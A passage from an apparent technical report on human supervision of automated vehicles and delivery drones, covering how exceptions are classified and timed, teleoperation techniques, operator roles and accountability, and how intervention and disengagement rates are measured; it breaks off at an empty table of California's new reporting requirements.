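Energy appears twice because low energy can cause an exception and also limit the time for dealing with other causes. A drone that flies around a storm has less charge left to wait over an occupied garden. If it then turns back with the parcel, an analyst could log the cause as weather, low energy or an unavailable landing site. The safest practice is to record the whole sequence and name the event that started it, because otherwise two analysts could draw up different tables of causes from the same flights.

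Aircraft also differ in that their operators have a duty to tell other people about problems. In the American system for small drones at low altitude, a company files the block of airspace and time that each flight will use. A network of service suppliers compares these plans to keep flights apart, with no air traffic controller directing the drones. According to Smith, Sadler and colleagues in *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, if a drone leaves its block or has a fault, the company must correct the problem. If it can't, it must notify the others affected as soon as practical and carry out a predictable contingency plan. A battery fault can therefore require an operator to manage the drone and also alert others nearby.

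The work may also continue after the drone lands. According to Aptima, a Federal Aviation Administration official told the working group's July 2025 meeting that security matters when a drone lands somewhere unplanned, and discussed the supervisor's role in managing such landings. Someone may have to keep bystanders away from the drone and arrange its recovery. A log that closes the exception at touchdown omits the time spent on these tasks.

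### The NASA and Uber walkthrough

Smith and colleagues studied how pilots perceive such events. NASA began working with Uber in early 2020 on a plan to deliver food by drone. The pandemic ruled out an ordinary simulator study, so the team ran a cognitive walkthrough, in which researchers lead a participant through a task and ask questions at each step. Ten people with experience of crewed or uncrewed flight took part by video call, in sessions of about 90 minutes each.

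Participants imagined supervising nine drones in San Diego. The drones flew preprogrammed routes of about 20 minutes between one base, one restaurant and nine delivery points. Slides showed a map, a timeline of the flights and the operator's action at each step.

Participants saw an uneventful example and then three kinds of contingency. In the simple contingency, one drone's battery failed and a backup took over automatically. In the complex contingency, the authorities closed a block of airspace, which affected four drones within several minutes. The operator could reroute them, send them back to base or change points on their routes. The compound contingency combined the battery failure with the closure and affected five drones.

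The number of drones affected was a poor guide to the number of steps in the task. The battery failure took five steps for one drone, and the closure took four steps for four drones. The compound case took eight. One decision can deal with several aircraft if they share a cause and the display lets the operator treat them together. (A later part of the report deals with how to simulate several exceptions at once.)

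Participants rated each scenario's likelihood on a five-point scale. The median was 4 for all three contingencies, and the airspace closure had the most consistently high ratings, with eight fours and two fives. Participants considered an unresolved battery failure more serious than an unresolved closure, because a drone without power can fall on someone.

The top urgency rating meant that someone had to act immediately, and the next meant that someone had to act soon. Four of the ten raters gave the top rating to the battery failure alone, four to the closure alone, and eight to the two combined. Neither problem was worse in itself when they occurred together, so the combination probably seemed more urgent because each problem left less time to deal with the other.

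The researchers also asked how many aircraft a person could normally manage at most. Shively and Sadler's October 2020 slides, *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, report that the answers averaged 12.8 and ranged from 5 to 20. Smith and colleagues round the average to 13.

The figure is less precise than its decimal point suggests. The highest answer was four times the lowest, and the question did not specify how often anything would go wrong. Someone who imagined one battery failure a week could give a very different answer from someone who imagined one every ten minutes. The participants also controlled nothing. They watched slides at a leisurely pace and saw the right response each time, which, as Smith and colleagues point out, probably made the time and workload seem more manageable than they would have been in practice. The figure is best read as the opinion of ten informed people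 about a system they had seen in pictures, and it shouldn't be used in a staffing plan.

Their comments are more useful, because several concern what an operator needs during an exception, which a question about the number of aircraft doesn't cover. They wanted more information about the batteries, more ways to respond, such as stopping a drone in mid-air, and a colleague who could take over some of the aircraft if things got bad.

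### Putting exceptions between operators and aircraft

The NASA working group's subgroup on interventions and exceptions has tried to build this into the notation with an m:E:N ratio, which places exceptions (E) between the operators (m) and the aircraft (N). Two companies might each have one operator for 20 drones. If one company's fleet produces a single exception in a shift and the other's produces ten an hour, their operators have very different jobs despite the same 1:20 ratio. Aptima reports that the notation is meant to highlight how much exceptions affect workload and safety. To use it in a calculation, a company would have to give E a unit, such as exceptions per hour, and include the time each exception takes.

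The evidence for this idea is mixed. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, note the group's suggestion that exceptions needing a person drive workload, rather than N itself, but also that earlier studies generally found workload to be sensitive to N. In an experiment they draw on, 12 licensed pilots made radio calls for simulated air taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area. Workload ratings were significantly higher with 12 aircraft than with four, and nearly reached the top of the scale with 12.

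Those calls were routine, and a northbound flight required seven of them for departure, arrival and passage through controlled airspace. At the average times measured with four aircraft, the seven calls add up to about 100 seconds of radio time per flight, even if nothing goes wrong, so each extra aircraft added work. The m:E:N idea fits operations in which a normal flight needs almost nothing from the operator, such as low-altitude drone delivery without voice calls to controllers. Where every flight involves routine tasks, a planner has to count those as well as the exceptions.

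The subgroup has also drawn up a taxonomy that describes exceptions by seven characteristics, so that analysts can begin to estimate each exception's effect on the operator. It does not appear to have published the list of characteristics. Its white paper was still a late draft in July 2025, and in February 2026 Aptima announced that members would work on white papers at a meeting that March. Until the list is public, other companies can't use it to classify their own exceptions or check whether two analysts would classify an exception the same way.

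The seven characteristics did not include likelihood. Aptima's account of the July 2025 meeting lists it as one that the subgroup had not yet covered and had to add before starting simulations. It was probably left out because the taxonomy describes what an exception does to a person once it has happened, and a battery failure, for example, demands the same attention whether such failures are common or rare.

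A simulation has to generate exceptions before it can calculate their effects, so it needs a frequency for each kind. Ratings like those from the walkthrough are not precise enough, because a 4 out of 5 could mean one closure in ten flights or one in a thousand. Likelihood also probably varies more than an exception's other properties. It depends on the place, the season, the software version and the number of flights, so a figure from one company may not hold for another, or for the same company a year later.

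### Time available and time required

Of all the demands that an exception makes, time is the easiest to compare across cars and aircraft. Time available runs from the start of the exception to the last moment at which a response would still achieve its purpose. Time required runs from the same start until the response takes effect. It includes the wait for a free operator, the time to understand and decide, and the time for the vehicle to receive the answer and act on it. The margin is the difference:

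margin = time available − time required

Handling time differs from time required because it covers only the period when the exception occupies the operator. In the record of the lorry at the junction, the car moved off 90 seconds after it stopped, so the time required was 90 seconds. The handling time was 75 seconds, because it excluded the initial wait but included the operator's check that the car had reached the side street.

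Published measurements often cover only part of the time an operator needs. Saephan and Sadler report that a radio exchange took 14.6 seconds on average with four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve. They measured from when the pilot pressed the talk button to the end of the exchange, which excludes the time the pilot needed to notice that a call was due or to finish another call first.

Some causes leave the operator no time to intervene. If the stag at the NEC jumps out 10 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 15 mph, the shuttle reaches it in about one and a half seconds. No remote operator could see the animal, understand the danger and brake in that time. Medojevic and colleagues recognise that a scenario can exceed the operator's abilities as well as the vehicle's. The shuttle has to deal with the stag by itself, and the operator's job begins afterwards, if the shuttle can't restart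 or has hit the animal.

The next table classifies two exceptions by cause and by demand on the operator: the diversion through the NEC's car parks, and the drone above the garden with the child and the dog. The times are invented.

| | Shuttle at the diversion | Drone above the garden |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | | |
| Source of the disturbance | Venue staff and temporary signs | A child and a dog on the landing spot |
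| What the software can't do | Interpret the signals and change its route | Find a clear place to land |
| **Demand** | | |
| What the operator must find out | Whether the diversion is official and where it leads | Whether the garden will clear, and whether another spot is safe |
| What the operator must decide | Whether to approve the new route | Whether to wait, land elsewhere or go home |
| Time available | 120 seconds, a limit set by the company | 150 seconds of spare charge |
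| Time required | 145 seconds | 60 seconds |
| If time runs out | The queue behind the shuttle grows | The drone flies home with the parcel |

The shuttle's request waits 25 seconds for an operator, who spends 40 seconds studying the signs and 60 seconds on the phone to the venue's control centre. Sending the route and setting off take another 20 seconds. The total exceeds the limit by 25 seconds, but the shuttle is standing still, so the main consequence is delay. The company could accept a longer limit, or it could arrange for the venue to send its traffic plans to the control room before each event, which would make the phone call unnecessary.

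The drone's operator opens the alert after 20 seconds, studies the image for 25 seconds and takes 15 seconds to choose another spot and send the command. That leaves a margin of 90 seconds. If the operator is busy with another aircraft and opens the alert only after two minutes, the response takes 160 seconds, and the drone has already turned for home by then. Faster software or a better camera image would save a few seconds at most. To protect the margin, the company has to reduce the wait, for example by putting alerts from hovering drones ahead of requests from vehicles that can stay where they are.

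A design change can give the operator more time to respond without removing the cause of the exception. In the walkthrough, a backup battery took over when the main one failed. The log would still show a battery failure, but the operator would have longer to respond than if the drone were about to lose power. If a company fits backups and then looks only at its table of causes, it will see no improvement.

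The event record described earlier contains most of what an analyst needs to calculate the time required, but it doesn't include the time available. It needs another field for the deadline and its cause, such as spare charge, an approaching aircraft or a company limit. For the lorry at the junction, the deadline under a two-minute limit would be 14:04:10, and the car moved off 30 seconds before that.

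## Sorting interventions by what the operator does and decides

The operator who helped the robotaxi at the blocked junction spent 75 seconds on three short messages. Steering the car past the cones remotely might have taken as long, but it would have required a wheel and pedals, a fast connection and the operator's full attention. In that case, companies could not tell the two interventions apart by handling time alone. They therefore also need to sort interventions by what the operator does and which decisions the operator makes.

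### Remote assistance and remote driving

SAE's J3016 defines two kinds of remote help. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information" that lets a trip continue when the software can't handle a situation. The software keeps performing the whole dynamic driving task, so the operator doesn't have to respond within a fraction of a second. Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of that task by a distant person, who may steer, brake or accelerate.

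In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) note that a Level 4 car stays at Level 4 while it receives advice. They classify it as Level 1 or 2 for any part of the trip when someone has to drive it remotely. Their survey also shows that job titles are a poor guide to what operators do. Nissan's mobility managers, Aurora's teleassist specialists and Waymo's fleet response specialists all provided remote assistance.

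An operator who draws a path on the camera image for the car to follow is hard to classify. J3016 gives providing a pathway as an example of remote assistance, but the classification also depends on what the car does by itself. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the lorry onto the drawn path. One car treats the path as a suggestion, detects the pedestrian and brakes. Another follows the path exactly, at the speed the operator set, and relies on the operator to watch for people. Detecting and reacting to objects is part of the dynamic driving task, so the second car's operator is doing some of the driving, even if the only control is a mouse.

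Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, make the same distinction. They class path drawing as remote assistance if the car plans its own movement around the operator's points, and as remote driving if the car only follows them. The difference can be small. In a 1995 system, the operator set a series of points and gave each one a speed, which made them an exact path that the vehicle followed without any planning of its own.

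Even then, the second car's operator doesn't meet J3016's definition of remote driving, which requires steering in real time. If the car also has automatic emergency braking, the software again does part of the watching for hazards. A reviewer will learn more from whether the operator or the software has to notice the pedestrian than from the label the company uses.

Identifying objects causes a similar problem. Recognising objects is part of the driving task, which the software should be performing alone, even though answering a car's query about whether an object on the road is a plastic bag looks like ordinary assistance. Under a strict reading of J3016, the operator could identify the bag but the car couldn't use the answer. Bogdoll and colleagues note the contradiction in a footnote and group such help with remote assistance anyway. An emergency stop from the control room is also hard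 to classify, because it is a form of braking. Majstorović and colleagues count it as remote monitoring, a third class for people who watch a vehicle and can do very little else.

### Six ways past the lorry

Suppose now that there is no side street, and the car can pass the lorry only by crossing a solid centre line. Majstorović and colleagues describe six techniques an operator could use, which differ in how much of the software's work the operator takes over. In the table, "refuse" means to stop a bad instruction or plan before the car carries it out.

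| Technique, and what the operator sends | Who plans | Who executes | Effect of a delay | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct control:** steering and pedal commands | Operator | Operator | Every correction arrives late | Only the operator |
| **Shared control:** the same commands | Operator | Operator, with the software correcting | Corrections arrive late, but the car avoids obstacles itself | Software |
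| **Trajectory guidance:** an exact path with speeds | Operator | Software | Steering is unaffected, but the operator reacts late to changes | Only the operator, in the basic form |
| **Waypoint guidance:** points to pass through | Operator roughly, software in detail | Software | The car waits longer | Software |
| **Perception correction:** "this area is free" | Software | Software | The car waits longer | The operator, by declining to correct |
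| **Path approval:** a choice among proposed paths | Software proposes, operator chooses | Software | The car waits longer | Both |

With direct control, the car sends video and other sensor data, and the operator responds with a steering wheel and pedals. If the round trip takes half a second, a car passing the lorry at 10 kilometres an hour moves about 1.4 metres between sending an image and receiving a command, not counting the operator's reaction time. Researchers have tried to compensate for this delay with displays that show the car's predicted current position. They have also proposed keeping a clear corridor ahead where the car can stop if the connection fails.

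Shared control uses the same wheel and pedals, but software checks each command before the car carries it out. The software typically predicts where the command would take the car over the next few seconds and changes it if the car would hit something or leave the road. In one system, the software's share of the control grows as the risk rises. Shared control depends on the software perceiving the road correctly. If it detects an obstacle that isn't there, it may block an operator who can see that the road is clear, and the operator then has to work out why the car isn't following commands.

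Trajectory guidance removes the need to steer over a delayed connection. In one version, the operator sends a few metres of path at a time, and the car stops at the end of each segment unless the next has arrived. If the connection is lost, the car therefore stops at a known place, but the operator can't change a segment while the car is driving it. Another version turns every movement of the steering wheel into a short path that ends in a standstill. This lets the operator react to changes but requires almost continuous steering again.

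With waypoint guidance, the operator clicks on points past the lorry. The software fits a drivable path to them and adjusts it to what the car's sensors detect. The car may deviate from the points or stop, and the operator may then have to click again, so progress can be jerky.

An operator can correct the car's perception and leave the planning to the car. The car sends its list of objects and its map of free space, and the operator compares them with the video. If the software has mistaken a cloud of steam for a wall, for example, the operator draws a shape around it and marks the area as free. The car drives on if this clears its intended path. The weakness is that the software usually relies on its perception to reject dangerous instructions, and here the instruction changes that perception. If the operator marks a real object as free space, the software may have no remaining reason to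 stop.

In path approval, the software searches for many possible paths, groups similar ones and shows the operator the best of each group. The operator picks one, and the software smooths and follows it. The operator can't send the vehicle down a path that hasn't been checked for obstacles, but is also limited to the paths the software proposes. Some versions favour paths that don't cross lane markings, which would make it harder to get past the lorry.

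Approval also comes in two forms. Dekker and Woods reproduce a ten-level scale of supervisory control, based on Sheridan's work, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. At one level, the software carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At the next, it goes ahead after a set time unless the operator vetoes it. The screen may look the same in both cases, but if the operator is busy with another vehicle, a car that needs approval stays where it is, while a car that only allows a veto moves when the time runs out.

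One event can involve several techniques. The operator might approve a path past a lorry, see the car stop again at a cone it has misread, mark the cone's correct position, and then take over the driving. A log should record each technique and its duration, because the most demanding one determines what training and connection the operator needed, even if it lasted only ten seconds.

### Matching techniques to exceptions

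Researchers have mostly tested these techniques one at a time, and the few comparisons all used direct control as the baseline. One found that correcting the car's perception put less mental load on operators than driving it directly. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) tried to compare all six techniques by asking experts.

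The team started from an analysis of 2,629 disengagements that companies reported in California between December 2020 and November 2021. They judged that 2,082 of these (79 per cent) had causes an operator could deal with remotely, such as a failure to detect an object or plan a path. They excluded broken actuators and general software failures. Because the reports rarely describe the scene in enough detail to reconstruct it, the researchers based their five scenarios on examples from other studies.

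Eight experts from universities and companies met in Munich. They read a description of each scenario, watched a simulator recording and spent 20 minutes rating the techniques, then held a ten-minute discussion. They also ranked the techniques for each scenario, with 1 as the best.

| Scenario | Direct control | Shared control | Trajectory guidance | Waypoint guidance | Path approval | Perception correction |
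|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather makes the car detect an object that isn't there | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cones mark new lanes through unmapped roadworks | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| The car gives way to a badly parked vehicle at a junction | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A double-parked vehicle blocks the lane beside a solid line | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The car won't turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

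Perception correction came first or last in every scenario. It suits the phantom object scenario, because removing the object solves the problem. At the left turn, the car doesn't use the gap, and half the experts thought that correcting its perception couldn't help at all. Shared control did badly with the phantom object and well where the operator had to respond to moving traffic or find a way through the roadworks.

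The result for the double-parked vehicle is puzzling because the vehicle is really there, and deleting it from the car's map would be dangerous. The technique makes sense here only if the operator can also change other things, such as which parts of the road the car may use. Brecht and colleagues mention such extensions, so the experts may have been rating a broader tool than the original, which only reclassified objects.

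Direct control ranked worst for speed, mental demand, risk from operator error and resistance to a bad connection, but best for controllability, meaning how well the operator can judge a situation and choose and carry out a response. Perception correction ranked worst for controllability. The experts pointed out that operators who control the vehicle directly can adjust as the situation develops, but generally can't change an instruction they have already sent.

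In the overall vote, shared control came first, with path approval and perception correction tied for second. Brecht and colleagues recommend building those three. Operators would use the two assistance techniques when the problem is static, clearly visible and confined to one spot. They would use shared control when they have to negotiate with other drivers, can't see far ahead or need to drive the car a long way.

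This is a sensible starting point for a design, but the numbers come from eight experts who hadn't used the six techniques side by side. The workshop showed the techniques only schematically, and the experts assumed that direct control and trajectory guidance came without collision avoidance. A real system would probably add emergency braking, which might make both compare better with the other techniques. The experts also assumed that an operator could disconnect right after sending an instruction. If the company requires the operator to watch until the car is past the lorry, path approval takes more of their time and loses part of its advantage.

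Brecht and colleagues also assumed software with separate parts for perceiving, planning and acting. Some newer systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands. This network may have no list of objects for an operator to correct, so a company that switches to one may have to redesign its operators' tools.

### Koopman's six roles

The six techniques describe how an operator influences a vehicle, but they leave out much of an operator's working day. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, starts from the jobs people do. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes six roles, each of which someone can fill on site or remotely. He calls the first role the operator, using the word much more narrowly than people in control rooms usually do.

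| Role | What the person does | Remote example |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | Runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering | Driving a car from a desk |
| Supervise | Watches the automation and steps in without being asked | Monitoring a car with an emergency stop button to hand |
| Decide and approve | Answers a specific question from the vehicle | Saying whether a traffic light is red |
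| Respond to incidents | Solves an open-ended problem | Getting a stuck car out, or talking to police after a crash |
| Stand by | Stays alert and ready to take on another role | Waiting for requests in a remote centre |
| Maintain | Diagnoses, repairs and services the vehicle | Judging whether a car with a warning light can finish its trip |

The middle roles differ in who must notice the problem and whether the vehicle proposes a solution. The role is supervision if the person has to notice the problem, and deciding if the vehicle has to detect it and request a decision. If the vehicle requests help without proposing an action, the role becomes incident response. The robotaxi that found no lawful path past the lorry needed an incident responder. If its software had proposed the side street and requested permission, the operator would only have had to decide whether to approve it.

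Whether operators supervise vehicles or only make decisions on request affects how many vehicles each person can handle. Someone who only responds to requests can take them one at a time and ignore the other vehicles, while a supervisor has to keep watching all of them, even when dealing with one. A company that calls its staff "assistants" but expects them to spot unreported trouble has therefore given them two jobs that compete for their attention.

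Koopman wrote the list in response to a dispute over whether robotaxi companies' remote staff are assistants or drivers. He says the industry regards them as assistants with no responsibility for safety. He traces this view to a 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which states that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the dynamic driving task). Koopman objects that recognising an object or reading a traffic light is part of that task. Bogdoll and colleagues found the same contradiction in J3016. Koopman adds that assistants' mistakes have already led to incidents on the road.

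His main argument is that an operator whose answer can change what the car does contributes to what happens next and has to take due care, and that asking is a waste of time if the answer can't change anything. The industry's best reply is that the car checks the answer and ignores dangerous advice. That works when the car can detect the danger itself, but a car that asks whether a light is red because glare has blinded its camera can't use that camera to catch a wrong answer. It might still brake for crossing traffic, but the operator's mistake has removed one of the safeguards.

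Koopman argues persuasively that assistants affect safety, but doesn't establish how much. An operator who approves a turn into an empty side street and one who reports the colour of a light at a busy junction fill the same role, but a mistake by the second is far more dangerous. The roles also don't show how often each kind of work arises. A company could use them to write job descriptions and training plans, but it would still need event records to work out staffing.

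### In, on, over and out of the loop

Aviation engineers often describe a person's role by its relation to a control loop. In common usage, a function can't proceed without the person in the loop. Someone on the loop watches the automation and can step in, and someone out of the loop plays no part. The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, an ASTM white paper from October 2023, uses it for a human who monitors and guides automation that has the authority to act without further permission. Other writers would call much of this "on the loop", so a safety case that uses these terms should define them.

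All four terms appeared in a draft guide that Pranav Nagarajan of DLR, the German Aerospace Center, presented to NASA's working group in July 2025. ASTM's members were still voting on the draft, and Nagarajan expected it to be published that autumn. ASTM published it in 2026 as F3758-26, *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems*, and lists it as an active standard, last updated on 14 July 2026.

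The guide provides methods for analysing how a design divides functions between a human pilot and the aircraft's systems. It doesn't recommend a particular division, and following it doesn't demonstrate compliance with any regulation. Its main limitation for remote supervision is that it assumes one pilot in command for one aircraft at a time. It doesn't explicitly consider m:N operations, and leaves applicants to judge how much of the guide applies.

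Participants at the 2025 meeting raised a more basic objection to the terms by asking "what loop?" The operator of the drone over the garden, for example, is out of the loop that keeps the drone level, on the loop that controls its descent, and in the loop when the software prompts for another landing spot. Calling the operator "on the loop" for the whole flight would hide the one decision that requires a person. The terms are useful if a company applies them to one function at a time, which the guide's methods allow.

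Classifying the operator's role in each function doesn't show whether one person can do everything. An operator might easily be on the loop for a single drone's descent. With 20 drones, the company also has to work out what a diagram drawn for one aircraft doesn't show: how many drones can descend at once, and whether the operator can watch them while choosing a landing spot for another.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

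A person's position in the loop also doesn't determine who must answer for what happens. ASTM distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Authority is the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility is the duty to complete an assigned task, and accountability is the obligation to answer for what was done. Lacher uses the same definitions to argue that software can have authority and responsibility but not accountability.

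Problems arise when responsibility and authority don't match. Suppose a company makes one operator responsible for keeping 20 drones clear of helicopters, but the software moves the drones out of the way by itself and the operator's screen offers no way to overrule it. The operator then has the responsibility without the authority. The analysis in the ASTM guide can show whether a person's or system's authority matches the responsibilities the design assigns to it.

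After a near miss, the company might still blame that operator. Researchers call this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame for a system they could barely influence. Aptima reports that when someone asked the aviation regulators at the 2025 meeting how to prevent this, they discussed how automation shifts authority and responsibility between roles. Earlier in the session, they had said that both the business and the person who put the aircraft in the air would remain accountable. That doesn't protect an operator who launches 20 drones and can't control what they do next.

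Koopman calls it "accountability laundering" to say that a computer was in charge, because a computer isn't a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. He also considers it unjust to scapegoat an operator whose job made mistakes inevitable. He thinks the company and the manufacturer should settle between themselves who pays, and an injured person shouldn't have to prove whether the human or the software was at fault.

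ASTM compares software to an outside repair shop. An airline can pay another firm to overhaul its engines but remains accountable for the work. Similarly, a drone company could hand decisions to software and remain accountable for them. But the white paper acknowledges that the airline sets the shop's procedures and can check that it follows them, whereas a drone company may not know how its supplier's software reaches a decision. The white paper therefore calls for software that is transparent enough to oversee and that can be configured to follow the company's procedures.

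Aviation also distinguishes the authority to control an aircraft from the authority to command it. Under American rules, the pilot in command may break a rule if an emergency requires it, and has to explain the decision afterwards. The company has no such power. If software does all the flying, a company could write permitted deviations into its procedures in advance and have the regulator approve them. The white paper leaves open, among other questions, whether that would count as exercising command and how command changes when one pilot is in charge of several flights.

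Similarly, a robotaxi may need to cross a solid line to pass a lorry. The software can steer across the line, but someone has to decide whether the circumstances justify it. If the operator approves the crossing, the event record should show that the operator authorised it and whether the software could still have refused. Otherwise, nobody can later establish whether the operator had the authority that the company's procedures assumed.

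### When to step in

An operator with the authority to intervene still has to decide when to use it. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed a system called free flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another. Air traffic controllers would step in only when something went wrong. The planners were applying management by exception, an idea from factory management. In 1911, Frederick Taylor recommended that managers receive short summaries with the exceptions marked, so they could leave routine matters alone.

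In 1999, Dekker and Woods published an experiment on what controllers would have to do under free flight. It didn't exist yet, so they devised a possible incident and asked professionals to solve it under the proposed rules. Four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and an airline pilot worked together from a still picture of a future radar screen. They had studied mock pages from future handbooks and had no time limit.

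In the incident, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft signalled that its radio had failed. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reports had also stopped. Nobody could tell how high it was, or whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base, where its airline had maintenance facilities.

One controller proposed controlling all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might space the traffic twice as widely as necessary. They considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a controller busy with an emergency wouldn't have time to listen. Controlling only the leading aircraft would mix two sets of rules in the same airspace and might steer planes towards each other. A general warning would help little because they couldn't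 say what the silent aircraft would do. One of them then asked whether they had to do anything, and the group never agreed on an intervention.

Dekker and Woods concluded that the timing of an intervention largely determines what kind it can be. A controller who acts early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so has to restrict many of them. These restrictions slow traffic, add to the controller's work and are hard to justify to pilots who see nothing wrong. A controller who waits will know more but will have time to instruct only a few aircraft, and the instructions have to be detailed and immediate, which makes late intervention hard to carry out.

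The experiment is good evidence that experienced people can get caught in this dilemma, but weaker evidence that they always will. Its six participants had read about the new rules but never worked under them. Dekker and Woods plausibly argue that training and experience can't remove the dilemma, but the experiment didn't test this. Real controllers would find the decision harder, because the participants had no time limit. Other incidents in the same series, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, showed the same link between when to intervene and how.

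The dilemma depends partly on what counts as an exception. Dekker and Woods call a disturbance in the traffic an anomaly, and reserve "exception" for a judgement that the pilots or software are not handling the disturbance well, or won't be able to. A supervisor may therefore have to recognise an exception before the automation has failed. For example, a drone flying around a storm without difficulty is dealing with an anomaly, which becomes an exception when the operator doubts that the drone will have enough charge left to get home.

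An alarm can tell the operator when to step in, say when the drone's charge falls below 30 per cent, but whoever sets the threshold is then making that decision. A high threshold produces alarms from drones that would not have needed help, while a low one means the operator takes over in the middle of a crisis. Dekker and Woods also object that such systems have only two states, with the software doing everything before the alarm and the human doing everything after it.

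They would rather have the software report how much it is compensating to keep things on track, and why, before it reaches its limit. The drone could show that its reserve is shrinking faster than planned because of a headwind, and the operator could look into it or leave it alone. They also recommend displays that show what is likely to happen next and let an operator spot unusual patterns at a glance. They suggest interventions between doing nothing and taking over, too. In one of their studies, controllers found that telling aircraft which area to avoid was sufficient, and easier than giving each one a route.

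The experiment did not test these replies, which come from the authors' reasoning and from other research. They also become harder to apply as the number of vehicles grows. One drone's comments on its battery are helpful, but comments from 20 drones could take up all of the operator's attention, so the software would again need a threshold for deciding which to show. Software also can't report a difficulty it doesn't detect, so the car that drives towards a fallen power line with full confidence would report no problem.

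Unlike the aircraft in the experiment, automated vehicles can be designed to stop or fly home if nobody intervenes, so a late intervention often causes only a delay. The dilemma remains for an operator who has to watch a moving vehicle and override it, because the software won't stop for a danger it hasn't recognised.

Experience may not teach operators when to intervene. Dekker and Woods expect that a close call after a late intervention will make people step in earlier. But after an early intervention, nobody sees what would have happened without it, so operators can't tell whether it was necessary. They may then go back to intervening late until the next close call. A company can interrupt this cycle by replaying the situation in a simulator without the early intervention and showing operators the results, though such replays are reliable for only a few seconds.

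## Measuring how often operators step in

A company that has sorted its events can count them, but a count means little by itself. Fifty requests for help in a day would be a lot for ten robotaxis and very few for a thousand. To compare fleets, or one fleet in different months, an analyst calculates a rate by dividing the number of events by the number of miles, hours, trips or flights operated.

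### How the denominator changes the comparison

Take an example fleet of robotaxis that send one request every 40 miles and average 20 mph. A car needs two hours to cover 40 miles, so it sends half a request per hour:

requests per vehicle-hour = average speed ÷ miles per request = 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5

If each request takes an operator two minutes, each car needs an operator for one minute in every hour, or about 1.7% of its operating time. Some requests will overlap, so one operator couldn't necessarily look after 60 such cars.

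The next table compares this fleet with an invented fleet of driverless lorries on motorways.

| | City robotaxis | Motorway lorries |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per request | 40 | 100 |
| Average speed | 20 mph | 60 mph |
| Length of a trip | 5 miles | 300 miles |
| Requests per 100 miles | 2.5 | 1 |
| Requests per vehicle-hour | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Requests per 100 trips | 12.5 | 300 |

Operators step in less often per mile for the lorries, but slightly more often per hour and 24 times as often per trip. Whoever schedules the control centre's staff needs the hourly rate, because operators work by the hour. The rate per mile is more useful to engineers who want to know how far the software can drive alone.

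Some exceptions depend on the number of trips or flights rather than on time or distance. For example, the garden where a drone is due to land may be occupied, regardless of how long the flight took. If one landing in 50 needs an operator, drones on 20-minute flights produce 0.06 of these exceptions per flight-hour, and drones on 10-minute flights produce 0.12. A company that cut its flights from 20 minutes to 10 by moving its base closer to its customers would double its hourly rate, even though landing was no harder than before.

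Speed also affects how often operators step in. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that new software from the American company Serve Robotics cut supervisors' interventions by a third. It also raised the robots' speed by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. The article doesn't give a denominator for the cut. If it is per mile and applies in those crowded places, a robot there needs two-thirds as many interventions per mile but covers at least one and a half times as many miles in an hour, so it would need an operator at least as often per hour as before.

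An hourly rate also needs a definition of which hours count. If the example robotaxis spend a third of their service time parked, waiting for passengers, their rate is 0.5 requests per hour of driving but 0.33 per hour in service.

### California's disengagement reports

Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles to report every year the miles driven in automated mode, the disengagements and their causes. Under the definition quoted in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a deactivation of automated driving because of a detected failure of the technology, or because safety required the test driver to take "immediate manual control of the vehicle". For a vehicle without a driver, it was a deactivation required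 for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

The reports covered only testing, so a company with a deployment permit, which allows it to carry paying passengers, did not have to report disengagements on those trips. As a company moved from testing to commercial service, the figures covered a smaller share of its driving. The reports also left out most remote assistance, because remote advice doesn't switch the automation off.

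Ranking companies by miles per disengagement could mislead, because each company had to judge for itself whether safety had required the driver to take over. If a car hesitates at a junction and the test driver grabs the wheel, one company might replay the scene, conclude that the car would have stopped in time, and leave the event out of its report. Another might tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt and report every case. The second company would rank lower, even though it may well be the more careful one.

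The California DMV seems to have read the rule more broadly than its wording suggests. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new regulations, describes the old reports as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". If that was the DMV's reading, companies could easily have differed over what to include in their reports.

Companies also chose where to test, and a car on quiet suburban streets encounters fewer situations that could lead to a disengagement than one in central San Francisco. Chance also matters when the counts are small. If two companies each drive 100,000 miles and report four and nine disengagements, the second has more than twice the rate of the first. But two equally good fleets with 13 disengagements between them would show a gap at least that large about one time in four.

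### What companies in California must report now

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in the regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026, saying that they had provided no meaningful safety insights. Companies must now report the following:

| Report | What counts | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
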